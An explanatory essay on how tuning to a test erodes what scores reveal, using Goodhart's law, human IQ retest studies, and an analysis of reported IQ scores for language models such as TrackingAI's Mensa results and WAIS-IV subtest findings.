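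The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, is an example of optimising for a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all sides accepted that entrants had designed their programs solely to win the prize for the year's best competitor. Judges could expose the programs with fairly unsubtle questions.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence a pass can lose. Suppose that 20% of systems have the ability in question, that 90% of those pass the test, and that only 2% of the others do. Then developers start tuning to the test, which means that they let the test or its score steer how they train, select, set up or report on their systems. Tuning raises the pass rate among systems without the ability to 60%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passing system has the ability:

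P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

where f is the pass rate without the ability. For 1,000 systems the results are as follows.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the ability that pass | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Systems without the ability that pass | 16 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
| Probability that a passing system has the ability | 92% | 27% |
| Probability that a failing system has the ability | 2.5% | 6% |

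The systems with the ability are as good as before, but a pass now raises the probability that a system has the ability from 20% to only 27%. Failing is still strong evidence that a system lacks the ability, because most systems that have it pass even after tuning.

When some developers tune their systems for a test, a pass also becomes weaker evidence for developers who did not, unless readers can verify that they did not. If half of the systems without the ability were tuned and readers cannot tell which, 31% of the systems without the ability pass, and readers can put only a 42% probability on any passing system having the ability.

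### Ability plus test-specific skill

Most tests produce a number instead of a pass or fail. A simple model for this case splits the score S into ability A and test-specific skill T:

S = A + T

Here T includes such things as practice with the question type and stored answers. Assume that A and T are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. The best estimate of ability from the score alone is then

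E[A | S] = S × var(A) / (var(A) + var(T))

where var stands for variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between test-takers. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability.

With var(A) = 0.8 and var(T) = 0.2, this share is 80%, and a score of 2 suggests an ability of 1.6. Suppose some developers tune heavily while others don't, so test-specific skill varies more and var(T) rises to 1.2. The share falls to 40%, and a score of 2 suggests an ability of 0.8. The estimate also becomes less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.69 instead of 0.40.

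Part of this drop occurs because a score of 2 is now less unusual. But the estimate falls even for a test-taker with the same rank. The expected ability of someone two standard deviations above the mean falls from 1.6 to about 1.13.

Tuning can also raise T for everyone by the same amount m, in which case the estimate becomes

E[A | S] = (S − m) × var(A) / (var(A) + var(T))

If m is 1 and var(T) is still 0.2, a score of 2 again suggests an ability of 0.8. This problem is easier to fix, because a uniform gain leaves the ranking unchanged and anyone who knows m can subtract it. The US correction for the Flynn effect works this way.

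The gain is a bigger problem when only some test-takers get it, because two systems of equal ability then get different scores, which breaks measurement invariance. In the extreme case where half of the test-takers gain 2 points and the others gain nothing, this alone raises var(T) by 1, from 0.2 to 1.2.

Assuming that A and T are independent is a simplification, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without it. In the model here, allowing A and T to be correlated changes the estimates only moderately. If the correlation is about 0.4, perhaps because able test-takers also pick up tricks faster, a score of 2 with var(T) = 1.2 suggests an ability of 0.86. If it is about −0.4, perhaps because weaker systems gain most from tuning, the same score suggests an ability of 0.67.

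### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers more broadly to the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people or processes optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The testing examples in the table do not come from that paper.

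| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for anything else that raises the score | A developer makes 100 equally able versions of a model and releases the one with the top score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual link between the score and the goal breaks down | People who solve hard matrix problems usually have many other skills, but a program built for matrices may have none |
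| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something that affects it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal | A researcher drills a model on one question format and forgets that the score used to reflect more than that |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A company that wants sales trains its model on the questions that buyers are likely to check |

The additive model is almost the same as Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional effect, in which the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. The effect occurs even if no one cheats. With var(T) = 0.2, the highest scorer among 100 equally able versions should score about 1.1 points above their average, entirely because of test-specific skill or luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest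 variant of Goodhart's law to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount if the variances are known. A higher score still means higher expected ability, but the expected difference in ability is smaller than the difference in scores.

Extremal effects are harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that underestimates wind speed when the wind is stronger than it was designed to measure. Data from ordinary days would not reveal the problem. Similarly, data from people would not reveal that a test of matrix problems can mislead when the test-taker is a program built only to solve them.

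El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied when the effect is strong enough that higher scores indicate worse results on the actual goal, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They found only a weak effect when the measure's errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

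A few systems with stored answers can produce the same result. In the earlier model, with var(A) = 0.8 and var(T) = 0.2, if one system in 1,000 has stored answers that add 5 points to its score, a score of 3 almost always comes from a system without them, and the expected ability at that score is about 2.35. Nearly every score of 5 comes from a system with stored answers, so the expected ability there is close to zero, the average. A system that scored 3 is therefore a better choice than one that scored 5 for someone who wants an able system.

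In the causal and adversarial kinds, people change the system rather than only choosing among systems. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. Test-taking skill is one reason the same students do well on both, so if the teacher trains that skill, the correlation is likely to fall. Whether or not the students are better off, their scores become less useful for further decisions.

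Tuning AI systems often combines several of these effects. A developer who drills a model on a benchmark raises the mean of T, and also the variance if competitors don't do the same. The effect is causal if the developer is fooling only themselves, and adversarial if they are trying to impress someone else. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but an adversary will look for new tricks after the test maker blocks the old ones.

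### What practice does to people's IQ scores

Psychologists face this problem with people, who often score higher the second time they take an IQ test. If general ability had improved, scores should rise most on the subtests that depend most on the general factor. te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, checked this by combining 64 studies of retesting and test training, with 26,990 people in total. ("g" is the psychologists' symbol for the general factor.)

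For each subtest, they compared the average gain with the subtest's loading, which measures how closely it tracks the general factor. A later article, te Nijenhuis (2014), gives the correlation between the two as −1.0 after statistical corrections. People gained most on the subtests that depended least on general ability, which suggests that they learned skills specific to particular tests.

This result cannot show that general ability stayed the same, because the method looks only at the pattern of gains. Gains of 5, 4 and 3 points on subtests with loadings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 also give a correlation of exactly −1, even though people improved on all three. *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) notes that other researchers have criticised the method on several grounds, and uses a different approach.

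Estrada and colleagues gave 477 psychology students four tests, then gave them again four weeks later. In between, 170 randomly assigned students practised memory tasks and 114 practised speed and attention tasks. The other 193 did not practise. All three groups improved, and a model with the same averages for each group fitted the data well.

| Test | Loading on the general factor | First average | Second average | Gain |
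|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 12.10 | 15.03 | 2.93 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 12.04 | 12.25 | 0.21 |
| Raven's advanced matrices | 0.61 | 10.47 | 11.88 | 1.41 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 11.71 | 13.29 | 1.58 |

If a rise in the general factor had caused these gains, they would be proportional to each test's loading on that factor. The gain in spatial relations would then imply a gain of about 2.7 points in abstract reasoning, but students gained only 0.21. Estrada and colleagues concluded that the general factor does not account for the improvement.

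The data support this less firmly than the study's title suggests. The gains on the other two tests were close to what the loadings predict, so much of the mismatch comes from the abstract reasoning test. Everyone also answered the odd-numbered questions first and the even-numbered ones later. If the even-numbered abstract reasoning questions were harder, that would have hidden some of the improvement. The 2007 pattern also did not recur, since the test with the highest loading had the largest gain.

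The group that did not practise is better evidence. These students improved as much as those who did, and four ordinary weeks at university are unlikely to have made them noticeably more intelligent. Familiarity with the tests is a simpler explanation.

The students' general factor scores in the two sessions also correlated at about 0.97 or higher, so practice hardly changed their ranking. This resembles the case where everyone's T rises by the same amount. Retesting barely distorts comparisons between people with equal practice, but it makes someone who has practised look better than an equally able person who hasn't.

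Some evidence suggests that practice may also raise general ability. Estrada and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Au and colleagues, which found that training on a demanding memory task raised scores on reasoning tests by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. An earlier meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme found that this kind of training improves performance on similar tasks but not on very different ones. Overall, practice seems to raise people's scores considerably more than it raises their general ability, and whether it raises general ability at all is still disputed.

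### When learning the ability is the easiest way to score well

So far we have considered tuning that raises T and leaves A unchanged. The strongest objection to the argument is that tuning can raise A too. If a test is broad and unpredictable enough, the easiest way to score well may be to acquire the ability. A student who doesn't know which chapters the exam will cover has a good reason to learn the whole book.

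The lookup table helps explain why, because it substitutes memory for intelligence, and the memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the test. Ned Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that the task of intelligence is to prevent such exponential growth. Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hájek to add a size requirement to the Turing test. A program of reasonable size would have to compress its information about the world, which the table does not do.

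Using several types of question also helps in the additive model. Suppose a test averages ten types of question, and each type has its own test-specific skill with a variance of 1.2. If these skills are independent, they partly cancel out, and their average has a variance of only 0.12. A score of 2 then suggests an ability of 1.74, compared with 0.8 for a test with one type of question. This is a good reason for the Wechsler scales to combine several quite different subtests.

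But the skills may not be independent. A developer who trains a model on all ten types raises all ten scores together, and this shared gain does not cancel out. If half of each skill's variance is common to all ten, a score of 2 suggests an ability of only about 1.1.

The effect of tuning on what a score shows therefore depends on how the tuning raises the score. Take the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 800 of which lack the ability, and suppose that training for the test gives the ability to 400 of them. Now 600 systems have it, and 540 of those pass. If the remaining 400 still pass only 2% of the time, the probability that a passing system has the ability is 98.5%, which is higher than before the tuning. If tricks instead let 60% of those 400 pass, the probability is 69%.

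The reply is therefore most convincing when several conditions hold:

- The pool of questions is too large to store, and the scored questions are new.
- No simple trick works across the pool.
- The developers cannot foresee the types of question well enough to prepare a separate method for each.
- Preparing many narrow methods would cost more than acquiring the general ability.

The last condition is harder to meet when developers have a lot of money. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, argues that a developer with enough data and computing power can use inefficient methods that would be impractical for anyone else. Hackett also discusses the idea of François Chollet, creator of the ARC puzzle benchmark, that a test of intelligence should contain tasks that the developers themselves had not encountered, which is stricter than leaving those tasks out of the training data. Hackett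 objects that developers can guess what a test will contain and generate practice material to match. They can guess more easily with the help of a language model trained on text about IQ tests and how people design them.

What is easy for a network to learn also differs from what takes its developers little effort. A network may learn a shortcut, as some did on RAVEN, even if the general method would have been more useful to its developers.

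The history of the Turing test gives this reply some support. Armstrong expected the first machines to pass to be specialists that could chat but do little else, and would be hopeless at planning. The systems that did well were general language models, trained mainly to predict text and follow instructions, and useful for many other things. Predicting a huge variety of text is a broad task, and tricks that work for one kind of text do little for most others. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, regards the result as less impressive than it seems, because the bar was low and fooling many people briefly is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours. Both points can be true, since the models have abilities well beyond conversation but the evidence for those abilities comes mostly from other tasks.

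### Looking at how a system gets its answers

Another response is to look inside the system. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that there are hard limits to what behavior can reveal about intelligence, and that researchers should uncover the mechanisms that produce the behavior instead of chasing high scores. Block's machine is the clearest case for this. Its replies give no sign that anything is wrong, but Block thinks its mechanism shows that it isn't intelligent.

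Block claimed that some internal mechanisms, such as retrieving someone else's answers, rule out intelligence, but he did not require a machine to work like a human brain. He imagined Martians who trade with people and contribute to human journals but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Withholding judgement until someone has explained the mechanism would also be too strict. Kaas draws on the philosopher James Moor, who accepted that evidence about a system's internal workings can overturn a conclusion based on its behavior. But Moor thought such a conclusion could be justified without that evidence, since people routinely conclude from behavior alone that other people think.

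Some philosophers doubt that Block's example supports even the first claim. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the deciding factor is the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. McDermott objects that a simple-looking mechanism can be misleading. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert it into an enormous table that gives the same replies for an hour, without programmers inventing the conversations. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original model with mental states should also credit the table with them, because the table is an optimised version of the same program.

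This makes it hard to say whether a lookup table could ever be intelligent, but it matters less for ordinary test scores. A program that looks up the answers to 35 published questions contains no hidden model of a mind, and no one expects its score to carry over to other questions. To find out whether a network's score will carry over, researchers can check, for example, whether the network uses the information in the question or relies on a pattern in the answer options.

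Evidence of this kind can restore some of a score's lost value. In the earlier example, 660 of 1,000 systems passed after tuning, and only 180 of them had the ability. Suppose an inspection finds stored answers or tricks in 80% of the passing systems that lack the ability, and wrongly flags 5% of those that have it. Then 267 systems pass both the test and the inspection, and 171 of them have the ability, so the probability that a passing system has the ability rises from 27% to 64%. A real inspection may be less accurate, because a neural network can have billions of weights and is far harder to read than a short program. It would also become less accurate if developers began training their systems to pass it.

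## Do language models' IQ scores mean what human IQ scores mean?

News outlets now regularly report IQ scores for language models, and the best models get scores that fewer than one person in 100 would reach. People with such scores usually have large vocabularies, good memories and good school grades. Whether the same is true of a language model depends partly on how the testers obtained its score.

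### How TrackingAI tests models

Most of the reported scores come from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website for comparing AI models. Its main test is the *IQ Test*, a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. It has 35 increasingly difficult matrix problems with six options each, and people have 25 minutes to complete it. Each correct answer earns one point, and wrong answers lose no points. IQ scores on the test range only from 85 to 145.

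The procedure for models is different, as Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains. Models that can process images get the original puzzles, while the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI can ask the same question up to ten times, and it scores the most recent answer. The published score averages the model's last seven attempts at the test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and has no error bars.

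The Mensa puzzles are public, so a model's training data may contain them and their answers. TrackingAI therefore keeps a second set of puzzles off the internet. This set has 100 pattern-recognition questions, according to CryptoSlate, and the set's makers intended it to be as difficult as the Mensa test, according to TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*.

| Date | Model | Public test | Unpublished set |
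|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 25 of 35 right | Ahead of other models |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2026 | xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, given images | 145 | |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | | 130 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | | 130 |
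| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | | 136 |

The o1 result comes from The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, and CryptoSlate reported the three April 2025 results. The public scores for April 2026 come from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, and that spring's score on the unpublished set comes from Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). The July figures come from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 on the unpublished set.

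The highest possible score on the public Mensa test is 145, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 73 on the text version of the test. Both scores are outside the range that Mensa Norway reports, so someone must have extended the scale.

The scores are also less precise than they look. The Deep Dive reported that o1 solved 25 of 35 puzzles, more than nine in ten people do, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119. If a perfect result earns 145, each of the last ten puzzles is worth about 2.6 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, third in the April 2026 ranking with 141, is only one or two puzzles short of 145. The choice of puzzles can change a score by more than that. A model that can solve 80% of puzzles of this kind would usually get between 23 and 33 right on a set of 35, a range of roughly 26 IQ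 points. Averaging seven attempts at the same 35 puzzles does not narrow that range.

### What the gap between the two sets shows

In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower on the unpublished set than on the public test, probably because its training data included some of the public puzzles or discussions of them.

But the unpublished set may be harder. Both tests need a reference group of people, and designing a set to be equally difficult doesn't establish that people find it so. CryptoSlate complained that TrackingAI had not explained how it converts answers into IQ scores. If the unpublished set scored people 20 points too low, o3's gap between the two tests would not be evidence of memorization.

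A scale that was too strict should lower every model's score by a similar amount, but the gap was 9 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 31 for GPT-4o. This suggests that something besides the scale is involved, such as different exposure to the public puzzles. The evidence is weak because each score is uncertain by ten points or more, and GPT-4o's score of 64 is far below the range that the Mensa scale covers.

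The trend on the unpublished matrix puzzles is more informative than the gap because it shows that models got better at solving them. The best score on that set rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026. An error in the scale would affect both scores, so it cannot easily explain the rise, and neither can answers copied from the web.

This doesn't show how the models improved. Keeping puzzles offline protects against memorized answers but not against practice, because a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. CryptoSlate reports that TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge this, and that models may have had some indirect exposure to the questions. Testing a commercial model also requires sending the puzzles to its developer's computers, so even unpublished puzzles are not strictly secret.

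### One model, two scores

The form of the question can affect the score more than the choice of model. In the April 2026 results, Ekonomim lists several models twice, once for the puzzles described in words and once for the original images.

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
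| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would be in the top 2 or 3% of people by one score and near the bottom eighth by the other. Part of the reason is that describing a puzzle in words solves part of it. In the earlier example with the triangles, circles and hexagons, a person has to notice that each cell contains a shape, some lines and an arrow. A description names all three and gives the arrow's direction, so the model only has to find the rules. Evans gave the ANALOGY program similar help.

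Neither a model's score on images nor its score on descriptions of them is clearly its "real" IQ. A model may score low on images because it misread them, even if its reasoning is sound. Descriptions avoid this problem, but a high score on them doesn't show that the model can interpret images, which the original test requires of everyone.

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores are stranger. Its 73 means about seven correct answers on the rough scale above, and random guessing would give about six. The closely related GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 133 on the same descriptions. A fault in running or scoring the test seems much more likely than a model that solves picture puzzles perfectly but cannot solve them in words. Money.bg attributes the 73 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which may be a mix-up, and says the model scored 130 on the unpublished set. If both scores belong to one model, the gap between them also suggests a fault.

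The gap between models' IQ scores on verbal and image questions seems to be shrinking. In 2025, CryptoSlate reported that o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test with words and 86 with images. By July 2026, according to ETtoday, the image version of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 on the unpublished set.

### An IQ without an IQ test

The AI IQ project, which appeared in May 2026, reports IQ figures for models that have not taken an IQ test. Its creator, Shea, takes results from 12 existing benchmarks and sorts them into four groups, as VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains:

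- Abstract reasoning, from two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles
- Mathematics, from two levels of FrontierMath, the AIME contest and ProofBench
- Programming, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified and SciCode
- Academic reasoning, from Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond

A curve converts each benchmark result into an implied IQ, and the final figure is the plain average of the four groups:

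IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_math + IQ_programming + IQ_academic)

According to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, Shea designed these curves himself and lowered the maximum for benchmarks that are easy to manipulate or too familiar to models. When the site launched, GPT-5.5 ranked first, with a score in the mid-130s.

A model's IQ score depends on the curves used to convert its benchmark results. Suppose one curve converts a result of 50% to an IQ of 120 and 80% to 140, with a straight line between them. A model that gets 65% then has an IQ of 130. Another designer might choose 115 and 130 for the same two points, which would lower the model's IQ to 122.5. In an ordinary IQ test, the conversion is based on a reference group's scores. No representative group of people has taken these 12 benchmarks, and most people would score close to zero on several of them.

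Shea's formula also averages the scores, which is not how psychologists combine them. Scoring 130 on four different tests is rarer than scoring 130 on one. If each pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the person's combined IQ is about 138, but Shea's formula would give 130. Making this correction for models would require deciding which population's correlations to use.

The project's site treats human IQ as a metaphor, and in that sense the project's scale is a reasonable way to summarise benchmarks. It covers far more than a test of 35 matrix puzzles does, including long programming tasks. The ranking may well be useful, but an IQ of 135 on this scale doesn't mean the model would beat 99% of people at any particular task.

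### Repeating digits backwards

TrackingAI at least uses a real IQ test, which Mensa scores relative to a human population. But reading a model's score as a human one also requires measurement invariance, which here means that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly. A standard memory task illustrates how this condition can fail.

In the backward digit task, the tester reads out some digits, such as 7 2 9 4 1, and the test-taker repeats them in reverse. A person has to hold the digits in mind while reordering them, which quickly becomes difficult as the list grows. The version in the WAIS-IV, the previous edition of the adult Wechsler test, stops at eight digits. The digits stay in a language model's input, so it can refer back to them as it writes each part of the answer instead of having to remember them.

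For example, suppose that in the Rasch model from the first section, reversing eight digits has a difficulty of 2 for people and −4 for a particular language model. A person with an ability of 0 then has a 12% chance of getting it right, and the language model with the same ability has a 98% chance. The task would make the model look far more able than the person, although we assumed they were equally able.

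Real scores show the effect clearly. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave parts of the WAIS-IV to six models from 2023 and 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The team left out the tasks that require drawing or handling objects, so there is no overall IQ. People average 10 on each subtest, with a standard deviation of 3, and the three indexes use the ordinary IQ scale. These are the results for four of the models:

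| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| General information | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Matrix reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Missing parts of pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbal comprehension index | 141 | 141 | 138 | 145 |
| Working memory index | 150 | 145 | 150 | 145 |
| Perceptual reasoning index | 58 | 50 | 52 | 81 |

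GPT-4o scored 19 for repeating digits, better than 99.9% of people, and 1 for matrix reasoning, worse than about 99.9%. If these subtests correlate at about 0.5 among people, an 18-point difference between them is six standard deviations and would occur in about one person in a billion. A psychologist could therefore safely predict that a person who scored 19 for repeating digits would be at least passable at matrix reasoning, but the same prediction about GPT-4o would have been completely wrong.

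The low matrix scores are out of date. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote 45 new matrix problems, some with more complicated rules than the WAIS-IV's, and accuracy on them rose from 29% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the digit scores have not become more meaningful. The newest models answered every question correctly on the team's own digit tasks, which use strings of up to 1,600 items.

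### Comparing people and models question by question

Subtest scores can hide differences between individual questions. Vocabulary questions get harder for people as the words get rarer. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 184 vocabulary questions, weighted towards rare words, and found that models did about equally well on common and rare words. On the other eight tasks, models did worse on the questions the team had designed to be harder. The order of difficulty for people therefore seems to hold for models on some kinds of question but not others.

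Small changes in wording can also affect models and people differently. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites an experiment on false-belief questions, which test whether the test-taker understands that someone else can be mistaken. GPT-4 got 97.5% right when an object in the story was placed in a box, but 0% when it was placed on a box. People would be unlikely to find one version so much harder than the other.

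Lin holds that researchers must establish measurement invariance before they interpret a direct comparison between people and models. Psychologists first check whether the same questions group together in both populations, and then whether each question tracks the ability equally strongly in both. To compare average scores, they must also rule out that one group finds a question easier at the same level of ability. Lin adds that the check may be necessary between models, or between different ways of asking the same question, which would apply to TrackingAI's puzzles in words and in pictures.

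This check is difficult to do for people and language models. To test whether a question is unusually easy for one group, researchers compare members of both groups who have equal ability, which they usually estimate from the other questions on the test. This works if most of the questions are fair. If a model has an advantage on half of them and a disadvantage on the other half, researchers have no agreed set of fair questions for estimating ability. They also need many independent test-takers, and seven attempts by the same model are not equivalent to seven people.

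### The dispute over analogies

In the best-known question-by-question comparison, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3, an early language model, on several kinds of analogy problem in 2023. They rewrote matrix problems as grids of digits, which GPT-3 could process and which were unlikely to be in its training data. GPT-3 did better on these problems than university students did, and the same features tended to make problems hard for both.

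The three psychologists also tested GPT-3 on letter-string problems, such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. GPT-3 did well on these too, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. They reordered the letters to make new alphabets and showed the new order with each problem. If b and u swap places, for example, part of the alphabet reads r s t b v w. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then r s t b should change to r s t v. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer r s t c. People remained accurate on these problems, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. If the models had learned the general idea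 of "the next letter", a new order should not have mattered so much.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, the test-taker has to locate a letter in a list and count from there, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run short programs, which could do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

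Repeating eight digits backwards strains human memory but is almost trivial for a model. GPT-4 had real trouble finding a letter's position in a short list, which people do easily. Each task has a side demand that affects one group more than the other, so the score reflects that demand as well as the ability the tester wants to measure.

The reply is convincing about the altered alphabets, since GPT-4 still had to work out the rule itself before a program could help. But Lewis and Mitchell later changed the digit matrices in two ways, and one of the changes also lowered the models' accuracy, which trouble with counting letters does not obviously explain.

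Later models have largely overcome the weakness that the reply depended on. In tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the correct reversal of a string of digits in 7 of 18 four-option questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 16 right, and Gemini 3.0 Flash got all 18. Accuracy at sorting mixed strings of letters and digits also rose, from 50% to 100%. Both tasks require a model to keep its place in a long, arbitrary sequence, though neither is an analogy problem. If Webb, Holyoak and Lu were right about the cause, current models should be able to solve analogies in altered alphabets without running programs. In any case, the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are poor evidence about models released in 2026.

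### Should models take human tests at all?

Some critics think that better comparisons would not solve the problem. In 2025 a group of them argued that treating a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing the model is. Psychologists base such tests on theories about people and calibrate them on a particular human population, so without separate validation nobody knows what the tests measure in anything else. These critics want tests made specifically for AI, though they are willing to borrow the methods psychologists use to build and validate tests.

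The argument is strongest against inferring a trait directly from a score. A model's answers to 35 puzzles don't show that it has an IQ of 136 in the sense that a person has one. The argument is a weaker reason to avoid human tests completely, because researchers could at least try to validate them for models, and a test made for AI would need validation too.

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) claims to have shown by experiment that human tests and language models are incompatible. The study uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and about 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Reddy questioned nine models on four of the broad abilities, though the list of models includes one twice. An exact-match rule gave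 a point only when the response was identical to the expected answer, and another language model judged whether each response contained the right idea.

Exact-match scores and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.175. On acquired knowledge, every model got 100% by exact match, while the judge's scores ranged from 25% to 62%. Reddy calls this statistically impossible if the measurement is valid, and concludes that applying human tests to language models is a category error.

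A fault in the scoring is a far simpler explanation. An exact-match rule is stricter than the judge, so it should not give full marks to responses that the judge rejects. Reddy's own example shows the opposite, with a long response naming Paris as the capital of France failing the exact match but satisfying the judge. The judge's printed instructions assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect responses, which may be a misprint, but it is in the most important line of the method. Reddy also calculates that eight perfect scores had a probability of about 10^−120, but this treats every question as a coin toss, and models that know the answers would routinely get perfect scores.

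The IQ figures have similar problems. Reddy's formula subtracts the human average from a model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, but the study doesn't report either number. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121.4 by one method and 80.7 by another. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as GPT-4 on all four abilities, whether scored by the judge or by exact match, yet its IQ is 85 and GPT-4's is 99. The results are good evidence that this scoring did not work, but they provide very little evidence about whether human tests can work for models.

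Reddy's smaller finding, that strict scoring penalises models for explaining their answers, is plausible. On quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 97% when graded by the judge but 28% by exact match. Testers can fix this by asking for only the answer or by using multiple-choice questions, as Mensa does.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben takes a more constructive approach. Freiesleben first asks what a word such as "reasoning" means when people apply it to a model. On one account of validity, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and causes the answers. That is hard to show for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing a particular place or adding numbers.

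Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account, which defines a quality by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations between that quality, other qualities and things that testers can observe. In CHC theory, for instance, reasoning consists of narrower tasks such as continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and should correlate with working memory and other broad abilities. Researchers would first write down such a network, then build tests for the narrow tasks and check whether the scores are related as expected.

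This answers much of the ontological objection, because it requires only that the scores behave as the word implies, not that the model have a human trait inside it. Freiesleben would start from the human network, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the researchers intend, and would revise that network if models turned out to be different. Researchers can also give one model hundreds of tests, which they can't do with a person.

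GPT-4o's results illustrate the approach. Under the human network, excellent working memory scores should go with decent reasoning scores, but GPT-4o had excellent working memory scores and matrix scores at the very bottom. A researcher would then have to conclude that digit span does not measure working memory in models, that the matrix test was measuring vision, or that the two abilities are related differently in models. Each explanation leads to further tests. But a network that can be adjusted to fit any result tests nothing, so researchers would need to decide in advance which results would make them stop using the word "reasoning" for models.

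Galatzer-Levy and colleagues defend human tests as a starting point, arguing that a comparison with people gives a meaningful baseline and that the Wechsler scales show strengths and weaknesses that a single total hides. Like the critics, they warn against assuming that human brains and language models have the same underlying structure. They also found that the human scale is too narrow to measure the full range of models' performance, since models were at the top of it for digits and at the bottom for matrices.

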